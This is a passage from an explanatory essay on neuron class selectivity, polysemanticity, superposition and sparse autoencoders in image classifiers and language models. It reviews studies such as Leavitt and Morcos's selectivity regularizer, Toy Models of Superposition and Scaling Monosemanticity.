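| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
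| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy was 51.57% without the regularizer and peaked at 53.60% with α = −1. It was above the unregularized level at every strength tested from −0.1 to −2.5. Once the mean selectivity index fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped further and further below that level.

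An index of 0.35 means that a neuron responds on average about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, so a typical neuron in an ordinary ResNet18 was already far from responding to only one class. At 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6, and at 0.01 the response to the preferred class is only about 2% stronger.

ResNet18's improved accuracy does not rule out a few vital cat neurons, because with a mean index of 0.22, as many as 22% of its neurons could in principle have had an index of 1. In the extreme ResNet20 result, the mean was 0.01, so no more than about 1% of neurons, averaged over the layers, could have had an index of 1. That network lost only about 2 points of accuracy, which is good evidence that a classifier can work with hardly any class-selective neurons.

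It is less clear that selectivity had been limiting ResNet18's accuracy. Many constraints on training improve a network's accuracy on new images, so some of the 2-point gain may have come from having a constraint at all. But a positive α of the same size reduced accuracy, so the direction of the constraint evidently mattered.

The effect of suppressing selectivity on accuracy also depended on the layer. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the first three layers, ResNet18 became more accurate and ResNet20 hardly changed. When they applied it only to the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point, and only with a weak penalty, while ResNet20 became less accurate. They concluded that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

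### Why more selectivity does harm

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the lowest strength (α) tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. At a strength of 2, the networks trained to reduce selectivity were about 6 percentage points more accurate than those trained to increase it.

A network's selectivity index can rise in unhelpful ways, and Leavitt and Morcos checked whether these explained the loss of accuracy. In ResNet20, a positive α left many neurons "dead", with an output of zero for every picture. Switching to an activation function that eliminated dead neurons did not restore the accuracy. A neuron can also have a high index because it responds to almost nothing. For example, if 10,000 pictures are divided equally into ten classes, a neuron that responds to only ten cat pictures has an index of 1, although it misses nearly all the cats.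 This was not the main problem either, because at α = 0.7 ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy while most of its neurons still responded to more than 80% of pictures.

One likely reason for the harm is that classes cannot easily share class-selective neurons. A neuron that responds to wheels helps the network recognise cars, bicycles and buses, but the regularizer pushes it to respond to only one of them. ResNet18's earliest layers have only 64 neurons each, so if every neuron in one of these layers responded to a single class, at least 136 of the 200 classes would have no neuron in that layer. A shortage of neurons cannot fully explain the harm, though, because the decline was even steeper in ResNet20, which learned only ten classes.

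Making neurons more specialised is sometimes harmless. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) tried to make neurons in very small networks monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature of the input. When only a few features were present at a time, changing the learning rate or the starting weights made the neurons more monosemantic without making the networks perform worse. A neuron that responds only to wheels would be monosemantic but could still have a modest class selectivity index. The harm Leavitt and Morcos found may therefore come only from forcing neurons to specialise in the output classes.

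In their Meta AI article, Leavitt and Morcos suggested that networks naturally learn as much class selectivity as they can without harming performance. This fits ResNet20 fairly well, but ResNet18's accuracy rose when they reduced its selectivity, so it had learned more than was best. They also argued that if a network can recognise cats equally well without cat neurons, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on them. This is a reasonable objection to treating such neurons as a general explanation of recognition, but a particular network may still rely on them, as the Places network relied on its bed neuron to recognise bedrooms.

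### Did the selectivity move to combinations of neurons?

The regularizer measures neurons one at a time, so a network could satisfy it by spreading selectivity over several neurons. Suppose neuron P has an average activation of 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and neuron Q has 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. With only these two classes, each neuron has a selectivity index of 0.2. But the combination 3P − 2Q averages 5 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives it an index of 1. A single neuron in the next layer can compute this combination.

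Adding a constant to a neuron's activation would also lower its selectivity index. A neuron with an average activation of 4 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1. Adding 196 to its activation for every picture lowers the index to about 0.01, but the next layer can subtract the 196.

Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks on whether the regularizer had only mixed the same signals differently. The first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which matches combinations of neurons in one network with combinations in another. It gives a distance of zero if one layer's activity is a reversible mixture of the other's, with or without constant offsets. Even networks trained in the same way differ somewhat because they start from different random weights, so the researchers used the distances between pairs of low-selectivity networks as a baseline. If the regularizer had only remixed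 the signals, the distances between low-selectivity and ordinary networks should have been similar to this baseline. They were larger at every regularization strength except the weakest in ResNet18.

This shows that the regularizer did more than change the mixture, but not that it removed selectivity. For the second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity, subtracting any constant offset before calculating the index. These directions were more selective than the individual neurons, as expected from a search that maximized selectivity. But this maximum, averaged over the whole network, also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so most of the reduction in selectivity seems to have been real.

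In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity was much the same whatever the penalty, so the network may well have moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos attributed this to the nearby output layer. Each output neuron computes a weighted combination of the signals it receives and has to give a higher score to its own class, so an accurate network must have some class-selective directions just below the output. The experiment shows that these directions do not have to line up with individual neurons, but not that a classifier can do without class selectivity altogether.

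### Blur, noise and deliberate attacks

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same regularizer to study performance on altered pictures as well as clean ones. Some alterations were natural corruptions, such as blur and noise, which are not aimed at any particular network. Others were adversarial, meaning that an attacker uses the network's own gradients to find small pixel changes that will make it give a wrong answer.

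Reducing selectivity improved performance on images with natural corruptions. Part of this benefit may have come from higher accuracy in general, since reducing selectivity also improved ResNet18's performance on clean images.

Adversarial changes reversed the effect, and networks with more selectivity held up better. Leavitt and Morcos looked for an explanation in the dimensionality of the early layers, roughly the number of independent ways their activity varies. Low-selectivity networks had higher dimensionality there, and adversarial changes increased it more than natural corruptions did. Leavitt and Morcos suggested that when more neurons respond to each picture, an attacker has more to exploit.

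These results complicate the comparison with car exhaust. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites both of Leavitt and Morcos's studies in arguing that selectivity is not necessary for better performance, which is true for accuracy on ordinary pictures. But if changing selectivity makes a network easier or harder to fool, selectivity is probably related to something important to how the network works. The regularizer also changed dimensionality, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes affected how easily the networks were fooled.

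### When selectivity appears during training

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos left open the question of why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. They returned to it three years later with Omkar Ranadive and two other colleagues in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet collection and measured selectivity after every epoch, or complete pass through the training images.

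ResNet-50 has four main modules, each containing several layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch, mostly within the first fifth of that epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs and slowly levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last. By the end of training, the average index was about 0.7 in the last module, 0.4 in the third, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two.

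Ranadive and colleagues then tested whether the network needed the early peak. They applied the regularizer to the first three modules with α = −20, far stronger than the values at which Leavitt and Morcos had seen serious damage. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the network clearly less accurate on both training and new pictures, but if they waited until epoch 5, it did almost as well as an ordinary network. Waiting only until epoch 1 avoided most of the harm, so the critical time seems to be the first epoch.

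Suppressing selectivity from the start of training did more harm when the penalty was stronger. With α = −1, starting at the beginning or at epoch 5 made little difference. With α = −5, the early start did some harm, and with α = −10 or −20 it did much more. This helps reconcile the result with the earlier experiments, in which ResNet18 improved even though the regularizer was on from the beginning. A network can apparently tolerate a modest reduction in early selectivity, but not the loss of nearly all of it.

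The early damage may also come partly from competition between the selectivity penalty and the classification loss, rather than from the lack of selective neurons itself. A ResNet-50 that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. With α = −20, a mean selectivity index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, so at the start of training the network can reduce its loss about as much by becoming less selective as by learning to classify. An equally large penalty did little harm when applied from epoch 5, but by then the network had useful features and may have needed only small adjustments to become less selective.

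The damage was also reversible. When the researchers switched the regularizer off after the first four epochs, the network's accuracy caught up with that of an ordinary network by about epoch 20, whereas a network trained with the regularizer on throughout had not recovered after 60 epochs. Ranadive and colleagues described early selectivity as critical to successful training, but this result suggests that a network that misses the early peak can still learn well once the suppression stops, perhaps by developing selective neurons later. In work they cite by Achille and colleagues, however, corrupted pictures early in training did permanent damage.

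Increasing selectivity with α = 10 or 20 during the first four epochs pushed the index in the first three modules towards 1 and made the network perform much worse. Smaller increases also hurt performance, even if they lasted only one epoch. Both too much and too little selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often in the early epochs, so disturbing the normal balance may itself be harmful.

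### A shortcut through the network

Ranadive and colleagues suggested that selective neurons appear early in training because the network is nearly linear then. Each layer of a linear network only computes weighted sums, so several layers can do no more than one, just as doubling a number and then tripling the result is the same as multiplying it by six. The nonlinear steps between layers let a deep network compute more than this, but it may make little use of them at first.

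If so, a neuron in an early layer that responds more to cats could influence the cat score almost directly, because the later layers and skip connections would pass its signal along with little change. Training would strengthen such neurons because they offer a quick, crude way to reduce errors. As the later layers learned to combine features in more complicated ways, these neurons would become less useful and selectivity would decline. The class-selective neurons in the early layers of a finished network would then be mostly left over from this earlier stage of training.

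The evidence for this comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers match in which images they represent as similar. CKA between the first and last modules was high in the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. This would be expected if the network started out nearly linear, but CKA can also be high for other reasons. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* shows cases where CKA gives counterintuitive results. Ranadive and colleagues presented the shortcut as speculation and said that the mechanism remained unknown.

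Robinson (2025) studied specialised neurons in artificial networks that help to predict recorded brain activity, and found that they can emerge in layers without nonlinear activation functions. Their emergence depends on how the network learns and not strictly on its architecture. These neurons are not necessarily class-selective, but the finding gives some indirect support to the idea that specialisation can arise from learning without serving a lasting purpose.

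Other results fit the shortcut account less well. Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing neurons in random order. Removing selective neurons from the first and third modules did more harm early in training than later, as the account predicts, but the trend was unclear in the second. In all three modules, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, even the early ones. This difference may be partly because very selective neurons are often inactive for most pictures, so setting them to zero changes little.

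In the last module, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. The study's appendix describes this as consistent with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, even though they had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers. The two experiments are not directly comparable because Morcos and colleagues removed one neuron at a time, which can miss the importance of neurons with spare copies, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed increasing numbers of neurons together. The newer result does agree with the finding that penalising selectivity in ResNet20's last three layers reduced its accuracy.

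In the smaller networks ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in the last two modules, yet strongly suppressing it from the start of training still did more harm than waiting until epoch 5. If the extra harm came from missing this early peak, it probably came from the third module, and the first two may not need a peak.

### From classes to features in language models

All these experiments used image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. Because language models have no such list, researchers have studied a related property, how monosemantic their neurons are, and have reached conflicting conclusions.

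Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning from Emergence* that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They silenced neurons that responded to French text in language models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. This mainly worsened the models' predictions of French, and it affected the larger models less. The evidence is weak, since a larger model may have more spare neurons for French.

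To reduce monosemanticity during training, they needed a measure that did not depend on labels. They used the squared distance of a neuron's activation from its average, divided by its variance:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

If a neuron has an average activation of 1 and a variance of 0.25, an activation of 4 gives φ = 36, while an activation of 1.5 gives φ = 1. High values indicate rare, strong responses, but a neuron can score high even if the inputs that cause those responses have nothing in common.

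Wang and colleagues wanted to make networks less monosemantic, but proved that simply blocking these strong responses does the opposite. Their method instead trains the neuron to respond less to the input that triggers the strong response, and trains the rest of the network to work without that response. They reported better performance on language, image and physics tasks, broadly in line with ResNet18's improvement on Tiny ImageNet.

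Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity*, disputed the supposed link between monosemanticity and model size. Using a measure based on the neurons' weights, they found that two larger versions of GPT-2 were more monosemantic than a medium-sized one, but that a still larger model of similar design was less monosemantic than all three. They thought comparing different models might be unreliable, because the models also differ in their training.

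Yan and colleagues therefore looked at how a single model changed during preference tuning, which trains a language model to favour answers people prefer. In GPT-2 models, tuning made the earlier layers more monosemantic by the same measure. They then added a regularizer that made a Llama model's responses to different inputs less alike, and reported that this improved the results of tuning.

This regularizer does not act on monosemanticity directly. Two inputs can activate entirely different groups of neurons even if every neuron also helps represent many other things. In the earlier four-name example of the superposition catastrophe, RACHEL and MONICA share no active neurons, but each of the four neurons is active for two names. The improvement may therefore have come from a distributed code whose patterns overlapped less.

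An average over all of a model's neurons may also hide opposite trends. Dravid and colleagues found that neurons shared by independently trained models become more selective as the models grow. They also tested DINOv2 vision models and image-generating diffusion models, using an AI model to judge whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responded to a single concept. In both families, larger models had a higher proportion of monosemantic neurons among the shared neurons and a lower proportion among the rest.

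## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Some of the researchers who studied single neurons most closely came to doubt that the neuron was the right unit to study, because they kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. They suspected that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they began to look for concepts in directions (weighted combinations of neurons) as well as in single neurons.

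### A car feature among the dog neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by examining its neurons and the weights between them. After thousands of hours, they believed that most neurons were understandable. One of their most thorough examples was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. They tested these neurons with photographs and artificial curves, worked out from the weights how earlier neurons excite them, and checked that later neurons use them to detect shapes such as circles. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. This is stronger evidence than a set of the pictures that excite a neuron most, because it covers how the network computes the neuron's response and where it uses that response.

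Other neurons were harder to explain. One in a later layer responded to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Activation maximization produced images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron did not seem to detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. Unlike the shop fronts and vegetables that activate a grocery-store neuron, cats and car fronts have no sensible category in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic.

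Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately.

Olah and colleagues observed one case of this mixing. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already detected cars separately, the mixing was not a failure to tell them from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that sharing saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

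Their main claim was therefore about features rather than neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction in one of its layers. In the simplest case, such as a neuron that responds only to curves, the direction has a single non-zero weight, on that neuron.

### CLIP and the Jennifer Aniston cell

A year later, many of the same researchers found more striking single neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images from the internet with their text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the part of CLIP that processes images. It responded to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of Spider-Man, and images of the word "spider".

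This revived the comparison with the Jennifer Aniston cell and the others that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had recorded. Those cells were remarkable because some responded to both a person's photograph and their written name. Earlier artificial neurons did not do this. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected people responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. CLIP had a neuron for the television series *Friends* that responded to Aniston.

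Goh and colleagues nevertheless thought "grandmother neuron" was a poor description, because these neurons also responded, though more weakly, to associated things. A Barack Obama neuron responded to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for mornings responded to pictures of breakfast. For a Donald Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This is evidence of high precision but not of high recall, as with the butterfly neuron's top 60 pictures.

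CLIP represented the vast majority of people it recognised with combinations of neurons. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, adds that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was in a direction in the model's activations or some more complicated pattern.

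Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. They could not interpret the other 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from about 64% to 88%. They also judged the neurons mainly by their strongest responses.

The model's neurons may resemble brain cells because the model was trained to match images with captions. Captions name people and topics, so this training rewards the model for treating Spider-Man's picture and his name alike. The brain might have developed similar responses in another way.

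### More features than dimensions

The car feature was only one example, and nobody had a complete list of InceptionV1's features to compare with its neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore studied very small networks trained on artificial data with known features. Each input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. With probability *S*, called the sparsity, a feature is absent and its value is 0. Otherwise, its value is a random number between 0 and 1.

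The network has to squeeze this list, *x*, into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction in the hidden layer, *h*, that stands for one feature. To recover a feature, the network multiplies *h* by that feature's direction and adds a constant, *b*. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

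loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*, and the loss is summed over the inputs.

Only *m* directions can be perpendicular to one another in *m* dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions, the network must ignore some features or give them overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others seem slightly present too.

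The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can represent one feature perfectly and always output the average value for the other. It can instead use *W* = (1, −1), so that *h* = x₁ − x₂. A positive *h* then indicates the first feature and a negative *h* the second. This works perfectly unless both features are present, when they partly cancel.

If each feature is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 when the network ignores one feature and p²/3 when the two share the dimension. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7. If both features are always present, ignoring one is better, with a loss of 0.083 against 0.333. If each is present 5% of the time, sharing is about 19 times better, with a loss of 0.0008 against 0.016.

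Elhage and colleagues found a sudden switch of this kind both in theory and in trained networks. The ReLU at the output is essential because it removes negative interference. Networks they trained without it never represented more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, and two dimensions, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the rest are 144° apart. If every direction has a length of 1, a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72°, or 0.31, to the reading for each of its neighbours, and cos 144°, or −0.81, to the readings for the other two. ReLU removes the negative interference, and setting *b* to −0.31 removes the positive interference as well. The network then gives these outputs:

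| Features present, each with a value of 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network's output for it is too weak, and the trained networks compensated with a smaller constant and slightly longer directions. The error in the last row is much worse, because the network misses both features that are present and outputs a weak signal for one that is absent. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the four-name example of the superposition catastrophe.

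Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more are present together in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise argues that in language models, interference would cancel any benefit from superposition if features were not highly sparse.

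A real layer has far more room than this. Olah and colleagues noted that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could represent many more features than it has neurons, with little overlap between any two features.

### What superposition predicts for neurons

The hidden layer in this small model has no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating the whole pentagon would change the numbers in *h* but not the output, so there is no reason for a feature to line up with either axis. When Elhage and colleagues also applied ReLU to the hidden layer, rotation did change the output, and features began to line up with individual neurons.

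How well features lined up with individual neurons depended on sparsity. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature, and the network left out the least important features. When features were rarer, neurons began to represent several. Some networks had both kinds of neuron. In one experiment, a network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons, and the neurons that represented the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Superposition is therefore compatible with a layer having a few neurons that respond only to cats, even if most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things.

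It could also explain why the pictures that activate a neuron most are misleading. In these networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Suppose a neuron's activation is the strength of a cat feature plus 0.3 times the strength of a car feature, and both strengths range from 0 to 1. A car alone can't raise the activation above 0.3, so the top pictures will all show cats. But the neuron also carries information about cars, which later layers may use.

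As superposition formed, the small networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes also more than tripled, because an attacker could exploit the interference between features. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks with less class selectivity were more vulnerable to such attacks. Other explanations are possible, though, and Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to apply their result to real networks.

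### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are sparse directions, it might be possible to recover them from a trained network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they trained on the first one's activity:

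1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of all 512 neurons at each position. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of these records.
2. Feed each record, *x*, into an encoder with many more outputs than there are neurons. Each output is fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where the weights wᵢ and the constants *b* and cᵢ are learned. These outputs are the strengths of the learned features.
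3. Rebuild the record as a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction for feature *i* and has a length of 1.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt record, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them end up at zero.
5. Examine the text that activates each feature, and change the feature's strength to see how the language model's output changes.

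The penalty in step 4 favours few features, as a small example shows. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3. The autoencoder could rebuild these activations from one feature per neuron, each with a strength of 3, for a total of 6. Or it could use a single feature whose direction lies halfway between the two neurons, with a strength of 3√2, or about 4.2. The single feature has the lower penalty, so if the two neurons often fire together in this way, the autoencoder will tend to learn that direction.

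Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical feature in this autoencoder was interpretable, and that several features affected the model's output in specific ways but did not correspond to any neuron.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activity.

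One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages. Changing a feature's strength could steer the model's output in a way that matched the feature's description.

Much of the larger autoencoders' capacity went unused. In the largest one, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured the model's computations.

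### What became of the old belief

Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of its 2023 work, reported "better units of analysis than individual neurons". Under this approach, neurons are no longer the natural parts of a network, but researchers still hope to find one element for each concept. A sparse autoencoder converts a distributed code over neurons into something much closer to a localist code over learned features. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to both words and pictures, as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron does.

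The new code is closer to Barlow's small groups of cardinal cells than to grandmother cells, since up to a few hundred features may describe a single token.

Even the definition of a feature refers to neurons. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define and considered three possibilities. For their paper, they had in mind roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. On this view, a mixed neuron in a small network is a compressed version of several neurons in an imaginary larger one, each representing a single feature.

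### Objections

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, and a cat produces the activity (1, 1) while a car produces (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both things, but the two directions are perpendicular, so later layers can recover each feature without interference. There are also only as many features as neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and the features are recoverable, rather than by whether individual neurons respond to several things.

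Bricken and colleagues found another way for mixed neurons to arise. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next token after four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's next token perfectly but can only give the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though it responds identically to A and B and so the network has not stored them as separate features. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

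Another objection is that the penalty pushes autoencoders to produce a sparse list of features whether or not the network computes with such features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and others, who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

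Shi and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder may split one of the network's features into several, and that the network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. Like Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they list instability as a known problem, since autoencoders trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. This is a reason to doubt that the features are the network's true parts, though an unstable set may still be useful for steering or monitoring a model.

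### Neurons that do specialise

While many researchers turned to learned features, others found new evidence that single neurons specialise. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data that fell into separate clusters. The networks had to predict a number from each input without being told the input's cluster. In each cluster, the number depended on a different direction in the input.

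They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed mostly towards the location of one cluster and the direction that mattered there. They then checked whether more than half of the neuron's total squared activation came from that cluster. Their results for four activation functions, in an easier task with 25 clusters and a harder one with 50, were:

| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Of these, mainly active for their cluster | Specialised, 50 clusters | Of these, mainly active for their cluster |
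|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 22% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% | 75% | 65% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 75% | 99% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 40% | 69% |

The "specialised" columns give shares of the neurons that contributed noticeably to the output. Multiplying the columns shows that about 10% to 75% of these neurons were both specialised and mainly active for one cluster. When the researchers randomised the directions of the neurons' weights, almost none counted as specialised.

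Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that a network of this kind can learn some clustered tasks from far fewer examples than methods that search for a single set of important directions across all the data. Specialised neurons may therefore help a network learn from less data.

These results are compatible with superposition. The networks had thousands of neurons and at most 50 clusters to represent, so the clusters did not have to share neurons. The networks also learned by reducing squared error, which Bricken and colleagues had pointed out need not favour mixed neurons the way next-token prediction does. Large language models have many more features to represent, so specialisation may be less common in them.

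In a 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that independently trained large models share. They ran two models on the same inputs and kept pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of shared neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have about three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by half or more.

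Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition between features for limited space. In their mathematical model, the most important features have neurons almost to themselves, and independently trained networks agree on which features these are. Less important features share neurons, in ways that differ from one network to the next. As the network grows, more features get neurons almost to themselves, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster. If this is right, a larger network comes closer to having one neuron per feature for its most important features, but most of its neurons still respond to several features.

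Dravid and colleagues used the activations of one shared neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. The neuron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98, compared with 0.06 for choosing at random. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

AlexNet's butterfly neuron did far worse than the JavaScript neuron, but its task was harder. JavaScript made up about 6% of the collection, while monarchs were far rarer among the photographs, and a whole function gives a neuron many chances to respond. The researchers chose the JavaScript neuron as an example, so its results do not show how reliable the other shared neurons are. Their evidence that these neurons become more selective in larger models comes from indirect measures, such as whether a neuron's output weights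 favour a small set of words.

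## Comparing neurons with other directions in a layer

A neuron that responds to JavaScript may detect it less well than some weighted combination of neurons in the same layer. Recordings and ablations of single neurons cannot reveal this, because they don't test combinations. Since 2013 researchers have compared neurons with random directions, with directions fitted to a concept, and with the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Neurons have generally done better than random directions and worse than well-chosen ones. In language models, though, small groups of neurons have recently proved more useful than many researchers expected.

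### Why the neurons' axes might be special

If layers only computed weighted sums, the axes of a layer's activity, one for each neuron, would be arbitrary. Suppose a layer's activity is *h* and the next layer multiplies it by the weights *W*. One could rotate the activity with a matrix *Q*, so that r = Qh, and give the next layer the weights WQᵀ:

WQᵀr = WQᵀQh = Wh

The next layer would compute the same sums, although every neuron in the rotated layer would respond to different things than before. As with the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' small network, nothing would make concepts line up with neurons.

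Rotating a layer's weighted sums before the activation function and rotating back afterwards can change the result, because the function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training can favor features that line up with neurons. Suppose a network performs better when it ignores weak evidence of wheels. A neuron that adds up only evidence of wheels can subtract a constant, and ReLU will then set any negative result to zero. If the neuron also adds up evidence of fur, a furry animal might push it over the threshold even when the image contains no wheel. Researchers say that a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture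 encourages features to line up with neurons. The architecture does not guarantee this alignment, and superposition favors mixing features within neurons.

### Two tests of random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that people who inspected single neurons were assuming that the neurons' axes were especially meaningful. To test this, they found the held-out images that most excited a neuron, then did the same for a random direction *v*. The score of an image *x* was

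⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

where φᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron *i*.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet. The top digits for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning was in the space as a whole, and that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting it.

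The evidence was a handful of rows of pictures, which the researchers judged by eye. They did not score how well the pictures in a row matched, and they acknowledged that the images that activate a direction most strongly do not explain how it responds to other images.

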